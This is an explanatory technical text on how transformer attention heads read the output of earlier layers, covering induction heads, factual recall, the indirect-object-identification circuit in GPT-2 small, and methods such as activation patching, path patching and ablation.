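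The proposed explanation starts with early heads that spread their attention fairly evenly over all preceding tokens. Their output combines with the position embeddings to give each position a modified position signal. Heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 use this signal to score later positions higher than earlier ones, but they also lower the score of any token that matches the current one. The causal mask rules out everything after the current token, so the previous token usually gets the highest score. The attention patterns of these heads are messy, but L4H11 appears to combine the outputs of at least six of them into a much cleaner pattern.

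This explanation also accounts for why L4H11 has difficulty when the same word occurs twice in a row. The early heads then lower the score of the previous token along with that of the current one. In a further test that supports the explanation, averaging the modified position signal in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's pattern, while doing so just before L4H11 did little harm.

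Most of the evidence is attention maps for individual prompts. The second experiment removed content as well as position information, because a position that cannot attend to its neighbour in four layers loses both. It shows that L4H11 depends on upstream content but does not prove that the six named heads supply it. Induction heads in later layers depend on earlier layers too, because they need to know which token came before each position. When asked to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 gives "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". Altering L4H11's attention and doubling its output made "pirate" the most likely next token, at 65%. Altering the attention without doubling the output changed little, perhaps because the earlier previous-token heads still provided the correct information.

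### What early layers add to a name

Early MLPs can add knowledge that appears nowhere in the text. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies queries such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". It uses about 1,200 queries for each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly.

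To find out what early layers add to the name, the researchers examined its last token, here "Music", because it is the only token of the name that can attend to all the others. They multiplied the residual stream at that token by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Joe Montana", layer 22 of GPT-J gave tokens such as "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback", which the embedding of "Montana" alone would hardly suggest. To measure this more generally, they calculated what share of the 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

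Most of the increase came from the MLPs. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP outputs at this position in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, the share measured at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

Later heads then bring the answer to the end of the sentence. In the middle and upper layers, blocking the final position from attending to the name reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer wrote a vector whose top-scoring token was the model's final answer in 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLPs.

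The researchers also gave later attention layers the name's vectors from an early layer. The tokens and the heads' weights were unchanged, but the attention layers extracted the answer up to 50% less often. This is direct evidence that the heads' success depends on what earlier layers have added to the name's vectors.

The heads also contribute knowledge stored in their own weights. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens suggested by the name's vector, so the heads do more than pass on whatever is most prominent. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's OV circuit already linked one of the name's tokens to the answer. These figures come from translating vectors into vocabulary tokens, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is approximate, especially in early layers.

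Later work changed two parts of this account, the first being how the model selects the right fact. Geva and colleagues describe the final position as sending a query for the requested attribute. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found less selection than this suggests in Pythia-2.8b. Some heads extract the same attributes from a name regardless of which attribute is requested. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend to the words "country of" and promote many countries, largely regardless of the person. A mixed group does both, and MLPs also promote answers of the requested type. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model predicts "Italy" because it fits both the building and the question, so all these sources promote it. The early enrichment of the name remains part of this explanation, but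 the model chooses among attributes largely by adding these contributions together.

The second change concerns where the enrichment comes from. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with 100 known facts each. Early MLPs were important in GPT models and most Llama models, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers seemed to matter as well. When the researchers corrupted the name with noise, restoring the clean output of early attention brought back much of the correct answer's probability. Zeroing the output of early attention layers at the name's last token also removed many subject-related words from the model's top predictions.

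A third test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the stream but kept the corrupted output of selected layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping the corrupted MLP outputs reduced the benefit of restoration by 84%, while keeping the corrupted attention outputs reduced it by only 8%. They argue that the test underestimates attention because information can take other routes around a blocked layer. But the results from zeroing early attention have another possible explanation. Attention has to combine the tokens of a name such as "Beats Music" before an MLP can respond to the whole name, so removing early attention could prevent the MLPs from finding the facts even if the attention layers store none of them.

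## How earlier layers change a head's queries, keys and values

A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so the output of an earlier layer can affect it in three ways. Elhage and colleagues call them query, key and value composition. Query and key composition change where the later head attends. Value composition changes what the head carries from the positions it attends to. Merullo and colleagues study an example of each in GPT-2 small:

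| Kind | Where the earlier head writes | What changes in the later head | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | At the destination | Which sources it attends to | Heads in layers 7 and 8 affect the heads that copy a name |
| Key composition | At a source | How much attention that source gets | Previous-token heads affect induction heads |
| Value composition | At a source | What it carries from that source | A head that detects repeated names affects the heads in layers 7 and 8 |

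The query and value examples both come from the sentence about Mary and John. Head L3H0 writes information at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Heads in layers 7 and 8 move that information to the word "to", where it changes the query of the name-copying heads so that they attend less to "John". Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of one of these heads, L8H10, with a vector along a single direction taken from its weights. Scaling this vector up or down switched a name-copying head's attention from one name to the other. The direction encoded whether to avoid the first or second name, regardless of what the names were.

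A vector written at a source can affect the key there, the value, or both.

### The four parts of an attention score

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the stream that a second-layer head reads at position $i$ is $x_i = e_i + a_i$. Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $a_i$ is the sum of what all the first-layer heads have written there. Leaving aside normalisation and position, the score becomes

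$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = e_i^{T} W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; a_i^{T} W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; e_i^{T} W_{QK}\, a_j \;+\; a_i^{T} W_{QK}\, a_j$$

| Term | Query side | Key side | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_i^{T} W_{QK}\, e_j$ | Direct | Direct | The two tokens |
| $a_i^{T} W_{QK}\, e_j$ | Composed | Direct | The destination's context with the source token |
| $e_i^{T} W_{QK}\, a_j$ | Direct | Composed | The destination token with the source's context |
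| $a_i^{T} W_{QK}\, a_j$ | Composed | Composed | The two contexts |

A first-layer head has only the direct term. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of calculation path expansion, because each term follows one path from the tokens to the score. Since $a_i$ and $a_j$ are sums over heads, each second-layer score in a model with twelve first-layer heads has 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

The score is the sum of these terms, and softmax exponentiates it. If one composed term adds 3 to a source's score, its attention weight relative to any other source grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. A single earlier head can therefore determine where a later head attends.

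### How an induction head works

Induction heads are the best-understood case of key composition. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. When induction heads form during training, the model gets much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

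One layer of attention is not enough for this, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, because B and the second A share no information at first. An earlier head has to supply it:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from B to the first A. It writes a vector at B that stands for "preceded by A". At every other position it likewise writes which token came before.
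2. At the second A, the induction head computes its query from the embedding of A. Its QK circuit gives a high score to any source whose "preceded by" vector names the same token. Only B has "preceded by A", so B gets most of the attention.
3. The embedding of B is still in the stream at B. The induction head's OV circuit reads it and raises the logit of B at the second A.

The score in step 2 comes from the term that is direct on the query side and composed on the key side. If the earlier head attends only to the previous token, this term is

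$$e_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

For the second A and the source B, both $e_i$ and $e_{j-1}$ are the embedding of A. The product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ must therefore match each token with itself. The direct term must not, or the head would attend to the first A instead of B. The two terms can differ because $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ turns the embedding of A into a different vector before writing it at B.

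An invented example shows how much depends on the earlier write. Take the text A B C D A with a start marker in front. The induction head gives a score of 8 to a source with a matching "preceded by" vector, 4 to the start marker and 0 to everything else. At the second A, its attention is:

| What the earlier head has written at each position | Start | First A | B | C | D | Second A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
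| The token one place back | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The token two places back | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The induction head's weights are the same in all three rows. Without the earlier head's output, the induction head attends to the start marker. Elhage and colleagues observed real induction heads doing this when the current token had not occurred before. If the earlier head attends two positions back, the induction head copies C.

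Olsson and colleagues tested whether the key is really what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one,

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number the head learns and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. Ordinary one-layer models improve little at predicting tokens late in a text compared with earlier ones. With the mixed keys they improved substantially, and models with two or more layers did so earlier in training.

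### The same role through query composition

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that work through the query. In this version, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position embedding. If the first A is in place 1, the stream at the second A then contains "place 1". The induction head's query matrix turns this into "place 2", so the head attends to B without any component having to write anything there.

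This requires position information that heads can move from one token to another. *Induction heads illustrated* points out that heads cannot do this in a model that adds position embeddings only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, because the values then contain no position to copy. Rotary models don't add position to the stream either, although a model might in principle recompute positions and store them there.

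Two induction heads can therefore behave identically on A B … A while depending on different information from earlier layers. Deleting "preceded by A" at B would disable one but not the other, which relies on the position copied to the second A.

### Evidence from random tokens and eigenvalues

To check that the heads follow the general rule and do not just reproduce common phrases, Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words usually follow each other don't help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. Olsson and colleagues later defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

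The test shows what a head does but not how, because a head that works through the query would also pass. The account above requires two matrices that map tokens to themselves, one for matching (the key-composed part of the QK circuit) and one for copying (the OV circuit). To find the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of both matrices. A nonzero vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $Mv = \lambda v$. In the copying matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in the induction heads the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

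There is a risk of circularity here, because the researchers had first noticed these heads for their strong key composition and then tested the key-composed term. They reply that strong composition does not imply positive eigenvalues, and that it implies nothing at all about the OV circuit. The reply seems right, but eigenvalues are an imperfect measure of copying. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

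has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, not proof.

### The composition score

To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use the ratio from the previous section, $\lVert R\,W \rVert_F / (\lVert R \rVert_F \lVert W \rVert_F)$. Here $W$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$, and $R$ is the later head's $W_{QK}$ for key composition, $W_{QK}^\top$ for query composition, and $W_{OV}$ for value composition. They then subtract the ratio that random matrices of the same shape would give.

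The original diagram of these scores for their two-layer model showed only one significant kind of link, key composition between the induction heads and a single first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token. They later found a bug in the code, which assumed that moving the last matrix of a product to the front leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged. This is true of the trace but not of the Frobenius norm. In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The three-step account is therefore a minimal version of what these heads do.

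The score is less informative in larger models. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small do not reliably score higher than random pairs. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports problems even in a two-layer model without MLPs. The strongest induction head in that model should be linked to two previous-token heads, but only one of the two pairs scored high, and many other pairs also had fairly high scores. One reason the paper gives is that a few directions with large weights can dominate the product.

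Their alternative ignores the size of the weights. It compares the subspace to which the earlier head writes with the subspace that the later head reads:

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. In GPT-2 small, $PK$ is 64 for identical subspaces and averages about 5.3 for random ones. In the two-layer model, $PK$ was large for both expected pairs and small for all others. In GPT-2 small, $PK$ is high between the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 and induction heads, and between L8H10 and heads that copy names. However, it is also high between L4H11 and many other heads.

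Merullo and colleagues kept the original score but split each head's matrices into 64 parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. This worked well for query and value composition. For instance, when scored against the name-copying head L9H9, one part of L8H6 was five standard deviations above the average part. The method did not work for the key composition between previous-token and induction heads, probably because a previous-token head needs many directions to convey which of 50,000 tokens came before, whereas "avoid the first name" fits into one.

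### Why the weights do not show that a connection is used

The composition score between two heads is the same for every text, but the connection it measures is not always active. When no token occurs twice in a text, the previous-token head still writes at every position, but none of the induction head's queries match a key. The induction head therefore attends to the start marker and contributes almost nothing.

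A layer in between can also erase the earlier output, as happens to L0H2's output in GELU-4L. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses a version of the score that accounts for the layers in between, but only to describe how the weights align. It relies on patching to establish cause and effect.

One direct test is to remove the earlier heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this in three models with about a billion active parameters or more, and measured how often each model's top prediction was correct on synthetic induction sequences:

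| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing them | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result for Pythia fits the account well, although all three models almost always failed the test even before any heads were removed. The results for OLMo and OLMoE are weaker evidence, because OLMo's accuracy was already too low to fall much, and removing random heads from OLMoE caused most of the same drop in accuracy.

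Removing a single earlier head may have little effect even if the proposed mechanism is correct, because other heads can do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model without MLPs to label images of handwritten characters from two labelled examples in the same sequence. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The induction heads were redundant too. The model reached 98% accuracy with only its strongest induction head, and about the same when that head was removed and all the others were kept.

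### Virtual attention heads

When one head's output becomes part of another head's value, the two together act like an additional head. Suppose head $h_1$ moves information from position $m$ to position $j$, and head $h_2$ then moves it from $j$ to $i$. Adding up over all intermediate positions gives

$$\sum_{m} \Big( \sum_{j} A^{h_2}_{ij} A^{h_1}_{jm} \Big)\, W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, e_m$$

The result of value composition has the same form as the output of an ordinary head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. If $h_1$ puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and $h_2$ puts 0.9 there, the virtual head puts 0.72 on the token two places back through this path. Query and key composition do not reduce to a new head because they change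 the attention patterns.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each a possible virtual head, and longer chains are possible too. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads could suit tasks too small to need a full head, such as tracking whether a text is in the past tense.

In their two-layer model, virtual heads mattered little. To measure their combined effect, the researchers ran the model several times with its attention patterns fixed:

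1. In a normal run, they recorded all the attention patterns.
2. In the next run, they forced the model to use these patterns and saved each head's output, but added nothing to the stream. Every head therefore read only the embeddings.
3. In a further run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. The prediction now included what each head contributes on its own, but nothing that had passed through two heads.

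The virtual heads' contribution is the difference in loss between the last run and the normal model, and it was fairly small. The test doesn't measure the effects of query and key composition, because fixing the attention patterns at their normal values leaves those effects intact. The researchers expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. The link from L3H0 to the heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small is one such case.

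### Matching longer contexts

Copying whatever followed the last A fails if different tokens have followed A earlier in the text. In "San Antonio … San Francisco … San", a minimal induction head would divide its attention between "Antonio" and "Francisco". The right choice depends on the wider context, which earlier heads can supply.

To match two tokens instead of one, the head must find a source whose two preceding tokens are the same, in order, as the previous token and the current token. It compares the current token with the token just before the source using the key-composed term, as before. It must also compare the previous token with the token two places before the source. This comparison uses information moved one place on the query side and two places on the key side, so it needs the term composed on both sides. If two sources each receive 0.50 of the attention and this term adds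 3 to the score of one, the split becomes 0.95 to 0.05.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that a two-layer induction circuit can do a softer version of this, in which each source is weighted by how well its context matches. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs than in two-layer models.

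In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) looked for context matching in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They built sequences from chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated the chunks in random order. After "c", the next token is "a" in one chunk and "b" in the other, so the current token alone is not enough to predict the next one.

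All three models learned to predict these sequences. In each, some induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to successors in all chunks. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance and the largest model lost most of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

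They then traced the contextual information to earlier heads. For each head, they trained a linear classifier on its weighted sum of values to tell whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. The classifiers for several heads were more than 90% accurate. One of these heads, head 4 in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends to the previous token. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for those in the right type of chunk.

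A previous-token head in a layer this late can also copy information that earlier heads moved to the previous token from further back. Saanum and colleagues suggest that a chain of such heads carries context forward one step at a time, which would be value composition. The induction head then uses the result in its queries and keys. The induction head could still find successors without the layer-13 head, so it presumably gets the identity of the preceding token from other heads.

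Removing one head tests only one pair, but a broader test gave similar results. When the researchers removed every head for which the classifier was more than 85% accurate, the models' accuracy and the induction heads' attention to the right successors both fell sharply. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B.

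The evidence from ordinary language is more limited. The researchers gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model 16 sentences, each in two versions with the examples in a different order. One sentence mentions San Antonio, San Francisco and their sights, and ends "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". An induction head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in layer 2 attended about equally to both. The words just before the last "San" do not repeat those before "San Antonio", so matching the preceding tokens cannot explain why the layer 19 head attended more to "Antonio". That head probably also reads information about meaning, such as the link between the Alamo and San Antonio, but this experiment did not test which earlier layers provide it.

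## Testing by intervention what a head reads

To find out which upstream content a head depends on, researchers change an activation while the model is running and measure the effect on the head or the prediction. The weights show only which earlier components the head could read, and an attention map shows only where the head attends on one text.

The best-known example is the work of Wang and colleagues on the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small. They call the task indirect object identification, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". They also traced a circuit of 26 heads for it, where a circuit is a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It averages 3.56, which means the correct name is about 35 times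 as probable as the other.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that have the same layout but differ in the property of interest.

1. Run the model on the second prompt and save one activation, such as the output of a certain head at "to".
2. Run the model on the first prompt, put the saved activation in the same place, and let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of a normal run on the first prompt.

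If the logit difference falls, the activation carried information that differs between the prompts and affects the model's answer. The result does not show which component supplied this information or which later components read it.

The choice of the second prompt also matters. If it contains different names but again repeats the second one, a head that signals "the second name has occurred twice" writes much the same vector in both runs. Patching the head's output then changes little, even if the model relies on that signal. Wang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using second prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

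The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Moving an activation from the three-name prompt into the normal run tests whether the model needs the information at that place. Moving a normal activation into the three-name run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. If two heads carry the same information, each would be enough by itself, so the model may not need either one.

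### Path patching

Patching the output of an early head affects every later component that reads it. To test a single connection, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only the route from one head (the sender) to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. The method takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and save all activations.
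2. Do the same for the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head's output held at its normal value, except that the sender gets its output from the three-name prompt. Record what the receiver would now be.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

If the receiver is a query, and if we ignore MLPs and normalisation, the query and the attention scores change by

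$$\Delta q_i = W_Q\left(h_i^{\text{new}} - h_i^{\text{orig}}\right), \qquad \Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\Delta q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $h_i$ is what the sender writes at position $i$. A drop in the logit difference in the last run supports a more specific conclusion than ordinary patching does. It shows that the sender affects the receiver without going through any other head, and that this effect matters for the answer. The connection may still pass through MLPs, because the third run recomputes them.

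### The circuit for the missing name

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts at each step. In the model, earlier heads first detect the repeated name. The heads in layers 7 and 8 (called S-inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the subject, "John") then carry this signal to "to", and name-mover heads use it in their queries to find and copy "Mary".

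| Receiver | Senders with a large effect | Where the senders mainly attend | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final stream at "to" | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "Mary" | Name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | The second "John" | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | L0H1, L3H0 | The first "John" | Duplicate-token heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | L5H5, L6H9 | "went", just after the first "John" | Induction heads |
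| Keys of the induction heads at "went" | L2H2, L4H11 | The previous token | Previous-token heads |

The second row shows why the same name movers attend to "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another. When the researchers patched the routes from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", even though their weights and the text had not changed.

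Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names, which path patching alone doesn't show. They took the stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the same name but lower its logit. The researchers suggest that these heads may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

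The last row of the table supports the key-based version of the induction mechanism over the query-based version on this task, though not for every text. Olsson and colleagues had seen evidence in GPT-2 of induction heads that work through their queries, but Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries on this task and found none with a significant effect.

If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

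The account is far from complete. The researchers could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they did not trace what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

A different circuit can also solve the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task with six names and a fixed layout. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names, and the other wrote roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one, so adding the outputs left mainly the correct name. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about which heads read which signals.

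### Token and position signals

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where it first occurred. To separate a token signal from a position signal, Wang and colleagues built variants of each sentence:

- With the first two names swapped ("When John and Mary went …, John gave"), the repeated name stays the same but its first occurrence moves.
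- With the second "John" replaced by "Mary", both the repeated name and its position change.
- With random names in the same arrangement, the position stays the same but the names are unrelated.

By combining these changes they got six versions, counting the original. They patched the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from each version into a run on the original sentence. The logit differences were:

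| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both signals are inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". Inverting only the position signal is enough to make it prefer "John", but inverting only the token signal is not. Wang and colleagues summarise the table as

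$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The formula comes out slightly too low in all six cases, so a small constant would improve it, but the two effects do seem to add up.

Lengthening the start of the sentence before patching barely changed the result (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal does not contain the absolute position of the first "John". The researchers expect it to mostly encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". However, swapping the first two names changes both this distance and the order of the names, so the six versions cannot show which of them the signal encodes. In a later experiment by Merullo and colleagues, one direction switched attention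 between the first and the second name, which fits the order explanation at least as well.

The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in a different repeated name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore come mainly from elsewhere. One likely source is the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention there and can read the stream's information about the name.

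### How many dimensions the signals need

A head in GPT-2 small reads 64 dimensions for its queries, but the signals that decide its attention may need far fewer. The tool for testing this is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For the QK circuit it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T}, \qquad \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

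Each part compares one direction at the destination with one direction at the source, with strength $\sigma_k$. Splitting an OV matrix in the same way gives the 64 parts per head described in the previous section.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the parts that align with name mover L9H9 carry the signal. They measured inhibition as L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the best-aligned part of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this measure by 7 to 14%, except for L7H3, where the effect was weak. They then kept only one of the 64 parts in each S-inhibition head. Keeping the best-aligned parts lowered the measure from 0.7 to 0.3, so four directions preserved a little under half of the effect. Keeping the strongest parts instead lowered it to 0.04, which shows that the strongest direction in a head's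 weights is not necessarily the one that matters on a task.

Patching a few directions can be misleading, because it may activate a pathway the model does not normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues patched the S-inhibition directions between nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, but changed the prediction in only 35% of cases. They cite earlier work in which a baseline had almost no effect, while a vector optimised for the purpose removed 111.5% of the logit difference and changed the prediction in 45.1% of cases. Their result is strong for directions taken straight from the weights.

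The link from L3H0 to the S-inhibition heads seems to need two directions. These directions span a plane, and adding a vector from it to the residual stream at one of the first two names changed which name L9H9 avoided. Merullo and colleagues also found a similar link in Pythia-160M, where one head inhibits another mainly through a single direction.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, found that the signals between heads on the same task very often involve only a few of a head's singular directions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a search problem. Given a head that attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing in that subspace.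 Because softmax makes this hard to compute, they replace the attention weight with a linear measure,

$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}$$

which is the source's score minus the average score of the other visible positions. If a source gets more than an equal share of the attention, $c_{ij}$ is positive. In their poster on this work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they report that the subspaces are consistently small and that intervening on them affects the model's performance. They also found signals that send heads to their resting position. In GPT-2 these signals act at the source, and in Google's Gemma-2 2B at the destination. So even a head that seems to be doing nothing may be responding to upstream content.

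The linear measure included too much. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the actual attention weight instead. They divide the input into pairs of one earlier component and one singular direction, then remove the most influential pairs until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For the missing-name task, this reduced the average circuit in GPT-2 small from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. In Gemma-2 2B, it reduced the connections from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used a single direction. The search favours such signals because it starts from single directions, but it can select several for the same component if the attention depends on them.

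A positive result from this method shows that the removed contributions were jointly necessary for one head's attention on one prompt, but not that this attention mattered for the answer. Franco and colleagues tested that separately by removing some of the signals during a run. This often changed performance on the task, although the residual stream before and after the removal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

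Because the method works on one prompt at a time, it can also show whether a head gets the same signals on every prompt. The signals differed with the order of the names in GPT-2 small and with small changes in wording in Pythia-160M, even though the prompts ask for the same kind of answer. Some signals lack a clear meaning. Automatically generated descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

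*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tests whether scores depend on only a few directions simply because a few very strong parts would dominate any score. It rotates the singular directions at random while keeping their strengths, and the scores then no longer depend on just a few directions. In Pythia models, the dependence on a few directions develops during training, and the largest contributions often come from some of the weakest parts. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' test, in which the strongest parts failed.

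### Ablation and frozen patterns

Patching swaps one specific piece of information for another. Ablation is cruder, because it removes a component's contribution altogether. Researchers have to choose what to put in its place, and that choice affects what the result means.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so the model can fail just because that constant is missing. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same sentence structure but three different names, so the average kept the information that the head writes a name but not which name it was or whether it had occurred twice. A drop in performance then shows that the model needs something that varies among prompts,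 and the reference set determines what counts as varying. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from another, usually unrelated, text. The inserted values are realistic, but the result depends on the text, so it has to be averaged over many texts.

Researchers can also replace only the attention pattern. If every visible position gets an equal weight, the head writes

$$\text{head}_i = W_{OV}\, \frac{1}{i} \sum_{j \le i} x_j$$

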